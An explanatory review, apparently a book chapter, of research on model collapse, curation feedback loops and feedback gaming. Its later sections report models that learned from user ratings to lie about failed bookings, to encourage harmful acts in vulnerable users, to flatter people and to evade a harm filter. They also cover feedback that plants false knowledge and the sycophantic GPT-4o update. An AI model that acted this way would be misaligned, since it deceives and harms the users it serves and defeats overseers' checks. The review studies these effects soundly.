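In the experiment without original data, each generation's text replaced everything before it. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) used linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship between inputs and an answer, to show that the result is very different when a developer keeps the old data.

Suppose there are d inputs, n examples per round and random noise of variance σ² in the answers. The first model learns from real answers. It then produces answers with fresh noise for the second model, and so on. After k rounds, the expected error compared with the true relationship is

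- σ²d/(n − d − 1) · k if each round's data replace the previous data
- σ²d/(n − d − 1) · (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/k²) if the data accumulate.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. When the data accumulate, the examples from round i make up 1/i of the training set at that point. Their noise therefore shifts the model only 1/i as far as it would if the model trained on those examples alone, and adds 1/i² as much to the squared error.

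Gerstgrasser and colleagues also considered a developer who discards the old data but generates a larger synthetic dataset each time, so each model trains on as much data as it would under accumulation. The table gives the error as a multiple of the first model's, and the figures for this third case are approximate.

| Rounds | Data replaced | Replaced by ever larger synthetic sets | Data accumulate |
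|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| Limit | None | None | 1.64 |

After ten rounds, replacing the training data each round gives about six and a half times the error of accumulating it. With replacement, larger synthetic sets slow the growth in error but do not stop it, because each new set comes entirely from the latest model.

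The researchers found the same pattern in language models with 9 million to 125 million weights, which they trained from scratch on simple children's stories. With replacement, the loss on the original stories rose each round, and by the eighth round a model was writing "Mamaing Grandma's possibilitant, twice would measure how much she lovedk". With accumulation, the loss stayed level or fell. The original stories, a fixed set of good text from outside the loop, protected the models even though the stories were themselves synthetic, written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

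In a parallel experiment with pictures of faces, the error still rose slowly even with accumulation. Details such as glasses disappeared, although the broad variety of faces survived.

### When a small synthetic share has a lasting cost

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reached a much gloomier conclusion, also from linear regression. They mixed real and synthetic examples, with a synthetic share p, and let c² measure how far the relationship in the synthetic data departs from the true one. When there are many more examples than inputs, the error is approximately

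σ²d/n + p²c².

More data shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged, so the error stops falling at p²c² unless the synthetic share goes to zero. Dohmatob and colleagues call this strong model collapse and warn that it can occur even when only 1% of the training data is synthetic.

That is true in the limit, but the penalty can be small. With p = 1%, σ² = 1 and c² = 1, the penalty is 0.0001, and the ordinary error falls to that level only with 10,000 examples per input. If half the data is synthetic and the other values are the same, the penalty is 0.25, and the ordinary error falls to that level with four examples per input. A small synthetic share matters mainly to developers with so much data that little other error remains, which may include developers of frontier models.

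The two regression results are compatible because the synthetic data differ. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' synthetic answers come from a model that learned from real data, and its errors shrink as the number of examples per round grows. Dohmatob and colleagues fix the error in advance, so a larger sample only reproduces it more precisely. Their main result therefore describes what happens when synthetic text is systematically wrong, as when a chatbot has a persistent false belief. Because they study a single round of mixing, the result doesn't show whether repetition makes the error worse.

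Researchers tested the idea on language by training GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on mixtures of original and synthetic children's stories. Moderate shares of synthetic stories slowed the improvement from additional data. The researchers expected improvement to level off eventually, but the experiment showed only the slowdown.

### Eight meanings of collapse

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, went through 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions:

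- a catastrophic rise in error on real data, where authors often leave "catastrophic" undefined
- any rise in error compared with training on real data alone
- an error that grows without limit over successive rounds
- variety that shrinks towards zero
- a change in how much a model gains from more data
- the loss or blurring of whole groups in the data
- the loss of rare cases
- the appearance of material that the real data would never contain.

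Whether a result counts as model collapse can depend on the definition used. In 2023, Alemohammad and colleagues repeatedly retrained an image generator on its own pictures of faces. An error score doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. They concluded that the model had collapsed because the error had risen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues looked at the same graph and concluded that the model had not collapsed, because the error had stopped rising.

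The *Nature* experiment has a similar problem. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, perplexity in OPT-125M's chains levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's, so the error did not grow without limit. They also do not think the result shows a loss of rare cases. It does count as collapse under the last definition, because later models produced text the first model would not have produced. Even the bell curve fails in two different ways. Its shrinking variance removes variety, while the drift in its mean makes its distance from the original curve grow without limit.

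Schaeffer and colleagues also argue that the usual experiments are unrealistic. In practice, synthetic text accumulates beside human text instead of replacing it, and developers train on more data each year and filter it better. They calculate that in the simplest copying model, the number of rounds before every output is identical grows in proportion to the size of the dataset. With about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the onset of collapse. They consider a catastrophic rise in error unlikely but expect models to lose rare material at an unknown rate.

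Their argument is about pretraining on the web. Post-training uses much less data and often starts from the previous checkpoint, so a developer can come closer to the conditions they call unrealistic.

### How much human text is enough

In 2023, Taori and Hashimoto proposed a condition for stable loops in *Data Feedback Loops*. A loop stays stable if the model is calibrated, meaning that its outputs have about the same proportions as its training data, and if new human data keep arriving. Suppose each model overstates some feature by a small amount δ compared with its training data, and each round adds m human examples and k model-written ones. The model's excess over the human proportion then settles at

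δ · (m + k)/m.

Suppose 60% of human letters open with "Dear", and each new model uses that opening one percentage point more often than its training data does. If each model trains on equal numbers of human letters and letters written by the previous model, the share of model-written letters that open with "Dear" levels off at 62%. With nine model-written letters for every human one, it levels off at 70%. With no human letters, it keeps rising.

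A model that favours probable outputs is not calibrated, and developers control how strongly it favours them with a setting called temperature. A temperature of 1 keeps the model's own probabilities, while a temperature of 0.5 squares them and rescales the results to add up to one. If a model gives "Dear" 60% and "Hi" 40%, it writes "Dear" 69% of the time at temperature 0.5. A successor that learns those proportions perfectly and uses the same temperature will write it 84% of the time, and the next one 96%. This narrowing happens even without sampling error, and a larger synthetic dataset does not reduce it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that the error rose faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.

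Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, calculated a ratio of human to synthetic data that guarantees stability. They concluded that developers need more human data than earlier work implied, because the measure of distance used in that work makes very different distributions look alike when there are many possible outputs. At temperature 1, if the rarest output has a probability of one in a thousand, the guarantee requires over two million human examples for each synthetic one. This ratio is sufficient for stability but not necessary, so it does not give developers a practical minimum. In the same equations, with temperature 1 and no training error, any positive amount of human data eventually brings the model back to the human distribution.

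Human data can become a vanishing share of the training set without causing collapse. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, proved this for maximum-likelihood models that satisfy standard smoothness conditions, when each round's data are added to the earlier data. The number of examples per round has to grow only slowly as the number of rounds increases. They also showed that keeping all the original data does not always prevent collapse, by constructing unusual models in which the first fit, to real data, is excellent but the second can fail badly.

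### Rapid collapse from a reused random seed

Some of the fastest collapses in experiments may be software artifacts. In *Break Step*, Liu and Han (2026) repeatedly trained models with 1 billion to 4 billion weights on their own continuations of Wikipedia passages. In one model, the share of four-word sequences that were unique fell from 98% to 15% in three rounds. With one line of code changed, the share ended at 95%.

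That line set the random seed, a number from which a program calculates its random choices. The software gave every request in a batch the same random choices and repeated them in the next round. Sampling therefore picked certain words repeatedly in unrelated texts, and training made those words still more probable. The rapid loss required both kinds of repetition. With a separate seed for each request, all seven models that had quickly lost variety retained it.

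Without the repeated seed, five of the eight models drifted slowly, and the other three became incoherent while their variety scores stayed high. A developer who monitors only variety would miss that failure. Liu and Han also found signs of a repeated seed in the released data of a peer-reviewed collapse study. A repeated seed cannot explain the *Nature* result, because that study used beam search, which makes no random choices.

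Early rounds can also look like progress. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) retrained two 7-billion-parameter models for ten rounds and measured how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. The score rose to 0.47 by the third round and fell to 0.31 by the tenth. The researchers compare this with experiments in which people pass an invented language from one learner to the next. In those experiments, the language first becomes more regular, then loses useful distinctions if nobody has to communicate with it. Keeping the 70% of passages that a separate model rated highest sustained the structure, while keeping a random 70% did not.

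### Code models that judge their own work

Developers can also filter synthetic text before training on it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (Song, Cai and Zhao, 2026) tested whether a model can filter its own output. In each of five rounds, four code models each wrote programs and trained on 5,000 of their own. Some runs used no filter. Others kept only programs that passed a fixed external check, either that the code compiled or that it was long enough and not too repetitive. In the rest, each model scored 20,000 of its own programs and kept the quarter it scored highest.

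The table shows the percentage of attempts that solved problems in HumanEval+, a set of small programming tasks. For each kind of filter, it gives the version with the best final score.

| Model | Before | No filter | External check | Own judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SantaCoder | 17.1 | 7.3 | 7.9 | 10.4 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.4 | 10.4 | 9.2 | 12.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 37.2 | 4.3 | 9.8 | 12.2 |
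| Code Llama-7B | 28.7 | 13.4 | 17.1 | 13.4 |

Every model ended well below its starting point. Self-judgement gave the best final score for three of the four models, even though it worked poorly as a filter. In Qwen's fifth round, 32.0% of the programs it chose would run, compared with 33.4% with no filter and 89.8% with the compile check. On another benchmark, MBPP+, self-judgement was best for only one model. The comparison is also uneven, because self-judgement kept a quarter of each model's programs, while the compile check kept most of Qwen's.

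Song and colleagues explain how self-judgement can fail with a short calculation. If a model writes program c with probability p(c) and accepts it with probability r(c), the share of c among accepted programs is

p(c) · r(c) / Z,

where Z is the overall acceptance rate. If the model likes everything it writes equally well, r(c) equals Z and the share is just p(c), as if there were no filter. In the clearest case, the model's scores for its own code rose while the code became less correct. The external checks were independent of the model but too weak, since a program can compile and still give the wrong answer. Tests of whether a program does its job would be a stronger check.

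### What this means for chat logs

Chat logs seem to be a source of new human text. Shumailov and colleagues expected data on people's interactions with language models to become more valuable as synthetic text spread across the web. Users' messages contain recent events, unfamiliar problems and personal ways of writing that the model could not have produced itself.

The model writes much of the text in a conversation log. If a user writes 30 words and receives a 300-word reply, a person wrote about 9% of the conversation. When a developer trains a model to imitate such exchanges, training usually makes the replies more probable and uses the user's messages only as context. The next model therefore learns to answer users' questions by imitating the previous model's replies.

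In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression, as in user conversations, the model supplies only the answers, and the error still grows when each round's answers replace the previous round's. New questions from users therefore do not prevent collapse by themselves. Hancock and colleagues' small chatbot also got worse after training on its own replies, even when the researchers kept only those that seemed to satisfy people.

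A user's correction is more useful because it can supply information the model lacked. If the woman with the hospital bill replies that the date of her operation is wrong, training on the corrected letter adds a fact that did not come from the model. Training on code that a programmer has repaired by hand does the same.

Users also paste in model-written text. A student may ask Claude to improve an essay that ChatGPT drafted, and a programmer may submit a file that an assistant wrote. A developer who treats everything in the user's turn as human-written will overestimate how much human-written text the data contains, and detectors of synthetic text are not reliable enough to separate the two.

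Live training like Cursor's comes closest to replacement, because it depends on fresh data from the current checkpoint. However, it uses rewards instead of copying the model's outputs, so the formulas for collapse do not carry over directly. Separately, users' choices can narrow a model's output even when the text they choose is good. None of the collapse experiments described here retrained a model over several rounds on logs from a live chatbot, so the speed of collapse in that setting is unknown.

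### Evidence from OpenAI's pretraining

If synthetic text were ruining the most advanced models in general, they should be getting worse at predicting real text, or at least improving more slowly. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's measurements of this in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). They cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same collection of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training.

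Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the record in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity used to fall by about 2% a year and now falls by about 14%.

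This is strong evidence against collapse, at least at OpenAI, if collapse means catastrophic or steadily growing error. It is weaker evidence against collapse under the other definitions, because average perplexity can improve while a model gets worse at rare material, and a test on one company's code would not reveal the loss of an unusual dialect or style of writing. It also doesn't show whether the same models would have improved even faster with less synthetic data.

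The record also covers only base models, which have had no post-training. A chatbot built on an excellent base model could still give narrower answers if its developer trained it on earlier replies.

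## How users' choices narrow what a model produces

If most users keep the milder of two letters about a hospital bill and the developer trains the next model on their choices, that model will produce fewer firm letters. Users' choices cause this narrowing, so it would happen even if training were perfect, unlike model collapse without selection, which comes from accumulated errors.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyzed this process mathematically and called it curation. Their main example was Midjourney, an image generator that offers four pictures for each request. Users pick one to enlarge, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains pictures chosen this way. A chatbot produces similar data when a user asks for a second draft and keeps one of the two.

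### Choosing one answer out of K

Let pₜ(x) be the probability that the model gives answer x in round t. For each request, the model writes K answers independently. Each answer has a reward r(x), which measures how much users like it, and the user picks answer xₖ with probability

e^r(xₖ) / [e^r(x₁) + … + e^r(x_K)].

Users therefore favour better answers but do not always choose them. If the rewards of two answers differ by 0.4, the better one wins about 60% of the time, and if they differ by 2, it wins about 88% of the time. The next model trains only on the winners and, by assumption, learns their proportions perfectly. This gives

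pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · H(x),

where H(x) is the average, over random sets of K − 1 rival answers from the current model, of

K · e^r(x) / [e^r(x) + the sum of e^r for the rivals].

An answer becomes more common if its H(x) is above 1 and rarer if its H(x) is below 1. H(x) is always less than K, so when users see two drafts, no answer's share can more than double in one round. An answer the model never gives stays at zero because users never get the chance to pick it.

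When K is very large, the rivals are a representative sample of the model's output, and H(x) approaches

e^r(x) / [average of e^r over the model's current answers].

### Two styles of letter

Suppose the model writes mild letters (style A) and firm letters (style B) equally often. Users see two drafts, and when they see one of each, they pick A 60% of the time. If A's current share is p, both drafts are mild with probability p², and the pair is mixed with probability 2p(1 − p). The next model's share of mild letters is

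p' = p² + 0.6 · 2p(1 − p) = p + 0.2p(1 − p).

A reaches 55% after one round, about 89% after ten, and more than 95% after fourteen. Users still choose the firm letter in 40% of mixed pairs, but by then fewer than one pair in ten is mixed, so users rarely get the chance to vote for firm letters.

Offering more drafts speeds up this narrowing if all users have the same tastes. In the limit of a very large number of drafts K, the ratio of mild to firm letters grows by half in every round, and A passes 95% after eight rounds.

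### Higher reward and less variety

Ferbach and colleagues proved that each round raises the average of e^r by at least

[(K − 1)/K] · Var(e^r) / e^r\*,

where Var is the variance and r\* is the highest reward among answers the first model can give. In the letter example, let e^r be 1.5 for mild letters and 1 for firm ones. The average starts at 1.25 and the variance at 0.0625. The formula guarantees an average of at least 1.271 after one round, and the actual figure is 1.275. Improvement depends on differences in reward, and the loop gradually removes those differences. In the long run, the average reaches its maximum and the variance falls to zero.

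A model can still give more than one answer when the variance in reward is zero. If several answers tie for the highest reward, the model keeps producing all of them in their original proportions. Exact ties are probably rare in practice, though, and sampling error would slowly reduce the variety among tied answers too.

Repeated curation is also closely related to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common form of post-training that uses human preferences as the reward signal. RLHF usually maximises

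average reward − β · (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the model's probabilities have changed. The second term is a form of regularisation, a penalty that discourages large changes, and β sets its strength. In the ideal solution, each answer's probability is proportional to p₀(x) · e^(r(x)/β). With large K, t rounds of curation give probabilities proportional to p₀(x) · e^(t·r(x)), which is the same formula with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to a β of 0.1 and a hundred rounds to 0.01. A company that simply imitates the answers its users keep is therefore doing a kind of preference training, with a penalty that weakens every round.

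Ferbach and colleagues tested these results on toy data and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, but not on text. In each round, their image generator made 50,000 pictures and trained on 2,500 winners. When the reward was a classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator's output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds. When the reward was instead the classifier's confidence in any class, the classes' shares of the output still became increasingly unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some classes than others. A preference for confident-sounding answers could likewise favour some subjects over others without any user intending it.

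### Adding reference data

A developer can limit the narrowing by mixing in reference data from outside the loop. Suppose half of each training set is a fixed collection with equal numbers of mild and firm letters. The update becomes

p' = 0.25 + 0.5 · [p + 0.2p(1 − p)],

and A settles near 55%. The table shows where it settles with other amounts of reference data.

| Reference data in each training set | Eventual share of mild letters |
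|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 1% | 98% |
| 10% | 79% |
| 25% | 64% |
| 50% | 55% |

Even 1% reference data keeps firm letters from disappearing, but they become very rare. With selection, the model settles somewhere between the reference data and what users pick. If there were no selection, any amount of human data would, under ideal conditions, eventually bring the model back to the human distribution.

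Ferbach and colleagues proved that the model stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the reference share is above (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of drafts. This threshold is 50% for two drafts and 75% for four. Zhao, Fu and Pham proved in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) that, under the same condition, the loop settles on a single distribution wherever it starts. The letter example settles with much less reference data, so the condition is not always necessary. In the CIFAR-10 experiment on confidence, the classes stayed roughly equal when two-thirds of each training set was real photographs, and the average reward still rose before levelling off.

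Zhao and colleagues also showed that without reference data, a tiny change in preferences can reverse the outcome. If users pick the mild letter in 50.1% of mixed pairs, mild letters eventually take over, but if they pick it in 49.9%, firm letters do. With two drafts per round and an advantage this small, raising a style's share from 50% to 95% takes nearly 1,500 rounds. That is too slow to matter to a company that releases a few models a year, but at one round every five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, it would take about ten months. If half the training data is reference data, the same change in preferences moves the final share by only about 0.1 percentage points. This work is purely theoretical.

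### When users disagree

A 60% preference for mild letters can arise in two ways. Every user might pick the mild draft 60% of the time, or 60% of users might always want mild letters and 40% always want firm ones. When users choose between two drafts, training updates the model the same way in both cases. In the second case, the 40% who want firm letters end up with a model that almost never writes them.

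With more drafts, people who want firm letters are more likely to find one. They can pick a firm letter unless all K drafts are mild, and the others can pick a mild letter unless all K are firm. The next share of mild letters is therefore

p' = 0.6 · [1 − (1 − p)^K] + 0.4 · p^K.

| Drafts per request | Eventual share of mild letters |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 80% |
| 4 | 68% |
| Very many | 60% |

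In this example, the minority's style survives if the minority's share of users multiplied by K, the number of drafts each user sees, is more than 1. A 40% minority needs three drafts and a 10% minority needs eleven, which is more than most users would want to read.

In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) proved a general result for large K when one preference decides a fraction q of the choices and a conflicting preference decides the rest. If the two preferences are distinct enough, the model keeps both kinds of answer, in shares close to q and 1 − q. Leakage, where choices under one preference also reinforce answers that the other favours, can shift these shares. For example, with q at 40% and a leakage factor of 0.1 in each direction, the first kind's share ends up between 33% and 44%. When the preferences were too similar,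 the researchers' toy model converged on a compromise between them.

Zhao and colleagues also allowed users to differ, but in their model one level of reward still takes over without reference data. This happens because they vary a user's taste independently for each answer. A user who likes one firm letter is then no more likely to like another in the same set, so the differences between users average out. Real people's tastes are more consistent, which makes Falahati and colleagues' assumption more realistic on this point, although their result needs many answers per choice.

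Falahati and colleagues tested alternating preferences on text as well as images. They trained GPT-2 with two preferred text lengths, and the model kept a wider range of lengths when the two were further apart. They then retrained Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 30 rounds, using one automatic judge of helpfulness and another of safety. Selecting for only one of these qualities made the answers worse on the other. Alternating between the judges kept both scores competitive, and about 60% of two-word sequences were unique, compared with 47% to 49% with a single judge.

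The image experiments were less encouraging for minority preferences. When two preferences each decided half the choices, the generator kept a mixture of classes. With a 70/30 split, the theory predicts an entropy of about 0.61. Entropy measures variety and is zero when all pictures belong to one class. The measured entropy was 0.04, which for two classes means over 99% of the pictures belonged to one of them.

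A developer could still use the idea deliberately, by letting different groups or judges decide different examples instead of averaging their scores, but would then have to set how often each group chooses.

### Preferences that follow the model

In the work described so far, users' tastes stay the same while the model changes. Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let the model influence tastes too in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*. After each round, users' preferences move a fraction β of the way towards the average features of the new model's output.

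In a simplified version with two styles, users have no preference at first, but the model happens to write 55% mild letters. After each round, the chance that users pick the mild draft from a mixed pair moves a tenth of the way towards the current share of mild letters. That share reaches 67% after ten rounds and passes 95% after eighteen, when users pick the mild draft in 73% of mixed pairs. If the model had started with 45% mild letters, firm letters would have reached the same shares. A survey at the end would correctly find that users prefer mild letters, but they would have that preference because the first model happened to write slightly more of them.

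Wei and colleagues call this winner lock-in. They proved that without reference data, any answer with distinctive features can take over if it starts with a large enough lead in both the model's output and users' preferences. With enough reference data, the loop reaches the same equilibrium from any starting point.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 and on news text, with classifiers standing in for users. When the simulated users initially preferred aeroplanes, the share of aeroplanes in the image generator's output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. An initial preference for cats shifted its output towards cats instead. Both runs stayed close to an even mix when 90% of each training set was real photographs. On text, an initial preference for sports led GPT-2 to write over 90% of its articles about sports by the tenth round, and a preference for science and technology had the same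 effect on that topic. Reference data helped here too, although GPT-2 did not produce even proportions when trained only on a balanced set of articles.

These experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes. In the main runs, β was 0.01, so users' preferences could close at most about 18% of the gap to the model's output in 20 rounds. The narrowing came almost entirely from the initial preference, as in Ferbach and colleagues' model. When Wei and colleagues raised β to 0.3, narrowing was slower at first, because users' tastes moved towards output that was still fairly balanced.

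The proof also requires far more reference data than the experiments needed. The amount depends on how sharply users' choices follow their preferences. At the setting used in the experiments, the guarantee applies only if fewer than one training example in ten billion comes from curation. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

Their most practical result is that reference data need not be balanced. They chose a reference set with extra pictures from four classes they wanted to protect. When this set supplied about a third of each training set, every protected class made up more than 8% of the output after 20 rounds. With a balanced reference set, each of the four classes made up only 6% to 8%, even though reference data made up half the training set. A developer worried about firm letters could collect more of those instead of more letters of every kind.

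### Hostile votes

Some people may vote for answers they do not want, for instance to damage a competitor's model. In the two-style example, suppose some hostile voters always pick the firm letter from a mixed pair, while the rest still pick the mild one 60% of the time. Once hostile voters make up more than one in six voters, the firm letter wins most mixed pairs and eventually takes over the model's output.

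In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) proved that a model still moves towards what ordinary users want if hostile voters' rewards are positively correlated with those of ordinary users. If the correlation is negative, it may not. In their image experiments, targeted votes pushed the generator towards the classes that users liked least. They did not test text.

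Reference data is only a partial defence. If 30% of voters in the letter example are hostile and half of each training set is balanced reference data, mild letters settle at 46%. This keeps firm letters from taking over but falls short of the 55% that honest votes would have produced. Wei and Zhang found the same pattern with images. Real photographs moved the output towards the mix in those photographs, not towards what users preferred. Filtering out unusual votes can also remove the honest choices of minority groups.

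Users' votes can also change what a model states as fact. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) describes how people with only ordinary user access could use feedback to plant false knowledge in a language model for everyone who uses it. A few hundred examples had a measurable effect. The effect persisted when the training data also contained honest feedback, and it carried over to ordinary conversations.

The curation model would not predict that last effect, because it treats each kind of request separately. A real language model uses the same weights for all requests, so votes on one kind of conversation can change its answers in another. A developer who checks only the conversations that received votes could miss the change.

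### When narrowing is what users want

Narrowing is an improvement when the answers that disappear are wrong. If a model gives the correct dose of a medicine in half its answers and a dangerous one in the other half, users who can recognise the correct dose will help remove the dangerous one. The same equations describe this case and the loss of firm letters, since in both the losing answer has a lower reward. The difference is whether the people who chose the losing answer had a good reason to want it.

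The effect of narrowing also depends on whether users can still get the rarer answer by asking for it. Zhao and colleagues point out that their results apply separately to each prompt. A request for "a firm letter" has its own set of answers, and users who ask for one will presumably pick firm ones. Narrowing then mainly affects people who leave the style open, including those who do not know that a firm letter would serve them better.

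The answer nearly everyone picks may not be the best one. The woman with the hospital bill chooses a draft within a minute of reading it, but she may wait weeks to find out whether the hospital reduces the bill. By then, her choice may already be in the training data.

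## Models that learn to please or mislead the people who rate them

When the woman with the hospital bill picked a draft, she could not yet know whether it would persuade the hospital. In the curation models, a choice like hers only makes some of the model's existing answers more common. A real language model can also learn new ways to earn good ratings. For example, it might start adding that hospitals almost always give in to such letters, because people rate the letter more highly when they read that claim. This is feedback gaming, in which a model earns good ratings by influencing or misleading the rater instead of doing the task well.

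### Why approval is an imperfect target

A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so ratings carry information about quality. However, people also like answers that agree with them, and they usually rate an answer before its consequences appear and without seeing everything the model did.

Suppose a chatbot tries to book a flight and the booking system returns an error. If the chatbot reports the error, 20% of users give it a thumbs-up. If it claims that the flight is booked, 90% of the users who believe it give a thumbs-up, and none of those who check do. Let c be the share of users who check before they rate. The false claim earns an average approval of 0.9(1 − c), so honesty earns more only if

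0.9(1 − c) < 0.2,

which means that c must be above 78%. Nearly everyone will discover the missing ticket eventually, but the rating reflects only what they knew when they clicked.

Paid reviewers have similar weaknesses, but a model usually has no information about the reviewer who will rate its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on reviewers in general. Users reveal their opinions, mood and knowledge in the conversation, and a model can adapt to each user. The newsletter Interconnects AI suggested that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and rates the answer.

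### Training on simulated thumbs-up ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model would learn to game ratings without being told to. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model whose safety training made it behave well in nearly all of their test conversations. In each round, the model talked with simulated users, and the researchers used KTO to train it on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings. They repeated this until user satisfaction stopped rising, then kept the checkpoint with the highest satisfaction, as a company probably would.

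Other language models simulated the users. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 opening situations. In three of the four settings, a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct estimated how a person would rate the reply. GPT-4o-mini did this in the fourth, because Llama's ratings there were too unrealistic.

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like conversations | Support for something harmful the user wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it, sometimes with practical advice |
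| Booking a ticket | Apparent success; reports of an error usually earned bad ratings | To claim success or talk the user out of the booking |
| Advice on trying something harmful for the first time | A user who tried it, enjoyed it and rated the rest of the chat more highly | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's opinion | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

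The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though KTO has no special method for finding new tactics. The model's answers vary at random, and training makes the better-rated ones more likely, so a slightly more encouraging answer in one round can lead to a much more encouraging one later. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion weights.

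In the booking test, which works like the flight example, the model called a booking tool that returned an error, but the user saw only the chat. After training, the model often claimed to have made the booking. In other conversations, it questioned whether the user should travel at all, for instance because of the weather in New York, or kept asking for details as if it had not yet tried to book.

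### Targeting two users in a hundred

In those runs, every user gave feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. That is realistic for bookings, because no user could see the error, but much less so for therapy, because many people would rate honest advice above encouragement to take drugs. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mix of users. A small group seemed gullible or overdependent on the chatbot and rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest seemed independent and rewarded good advice.

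Even when vulnerable users made up only 2% of all users, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while still giving the others suitable advice. The user descriptions contained hints about character, but the researchers found the same effect when they did not tell the model that the vulnerable users were gullible, as long as some detail distinguished the two groups.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a developer could miss this. Suppose honest advice earns a thumbs-up from 80% of ordinary users and 20% of vulnerable ones, while harmful encouragement earns one from 10% and 90%. If 2% of users are vulnerable, average approval is

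- 78.8% if the model gives everyone honest advice
- 11.6% if it gives everyone harmful encouragement
- 80.2% if it encourages only the vulnerable users.

Targeting the 2% of users who are vulnerable raises approval among them from 20% to 90%, so training strongly pushes the model to change its answers to them. Average approval rises by only 1.4 points, which would look like an ordinary improvement. The other 98% of users do little to prevent the targeting, because the model can learn different answers for different kinds of conversation.

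Williams and colleagues also ran public tests for sycophancy and toxic language. Training often left the scores unchanged, even when all users had rewarded harmful answers. When only 2% of users had done so, the trained model scored about the same as the original. The researchers think the test questions lacked the cues that triggered the harmful behaviour, which is a general weakness of behavioural tests.

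Williams and colleagues then let a model from the therapy experiment write out its reasoning before it answered. The model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, sometimes misreading the user's situation to do so. It had not written out its reasoning during this training, so rewarding the answers alone was enough to distort its explanations. Such explanations do not always reflect how a model reaches an answer, and the researchers are cautious about calling the manipulation deliberate.

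### Two safeguards that partly backfired

One safeguard was to mix ordinary safety examples into each round of training. In the therapy setting, this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve scores on the public tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have concluded that the safeguard worked.

The other safeguard used GPT-4o-mini to filter the conversations before training, rejecting those in which the chatbot had behaved harmfully. Williams and colleagues tried asking it a simple question, giving it written principles, having it score harm from one to five, and using the rejected conversations as negative examples. The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly best.

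In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about successful bookings. The model instead learned to steer users away from booking, which the filter was less likely to recognise as harmful. Users would discover a false booking at the airport, but they may never suspect anything if the model persuades them to stay at home because of the weather. Cursor's Composer had made a similar change when it began asking questions to avoid risky edits.

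In the therapy and political settings, the filter caught much of the obviously harmful material, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from borderline conversations that passed. If a filter rejects every answer above a certain level of harm, the most encouraging answer just below that level can still earn the best rating. The trained model may then exceed that level in new conversations.

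### How much the simulation can show

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions for the simulated users, so a critic could object that they decided in advance that bad behaviour would be rewarded. They accept that the feedback does not represent real users in every setting, and they call the setting that involves trying something harmful unrealistic.

They reply that their argument requires only that a small minority of users reward harmful answers. They also cite a study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human annotators' judgements learned to mislead those annotators on factual and coding questions. Users should be easier to manipulate than annotators because they reveal more about themselves. Running the therapy experiment on real users would have been expensive and hard to defend ethically.

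The reply is convincing for bookings, because it depends only on what people can see. It is weaker for the 2% result. The simulated vulnerable users were recognisably different from the others and consistently rewarded harmful answers, whereas real ratings are sparse and noisy. A real chatbot also trains on other reward signals, which could outweigh a few votes for harmful answers. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce targeted manipulation without anyone intending it, but it doesn't show how often this happens in commercial products.

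### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case in a live product is OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

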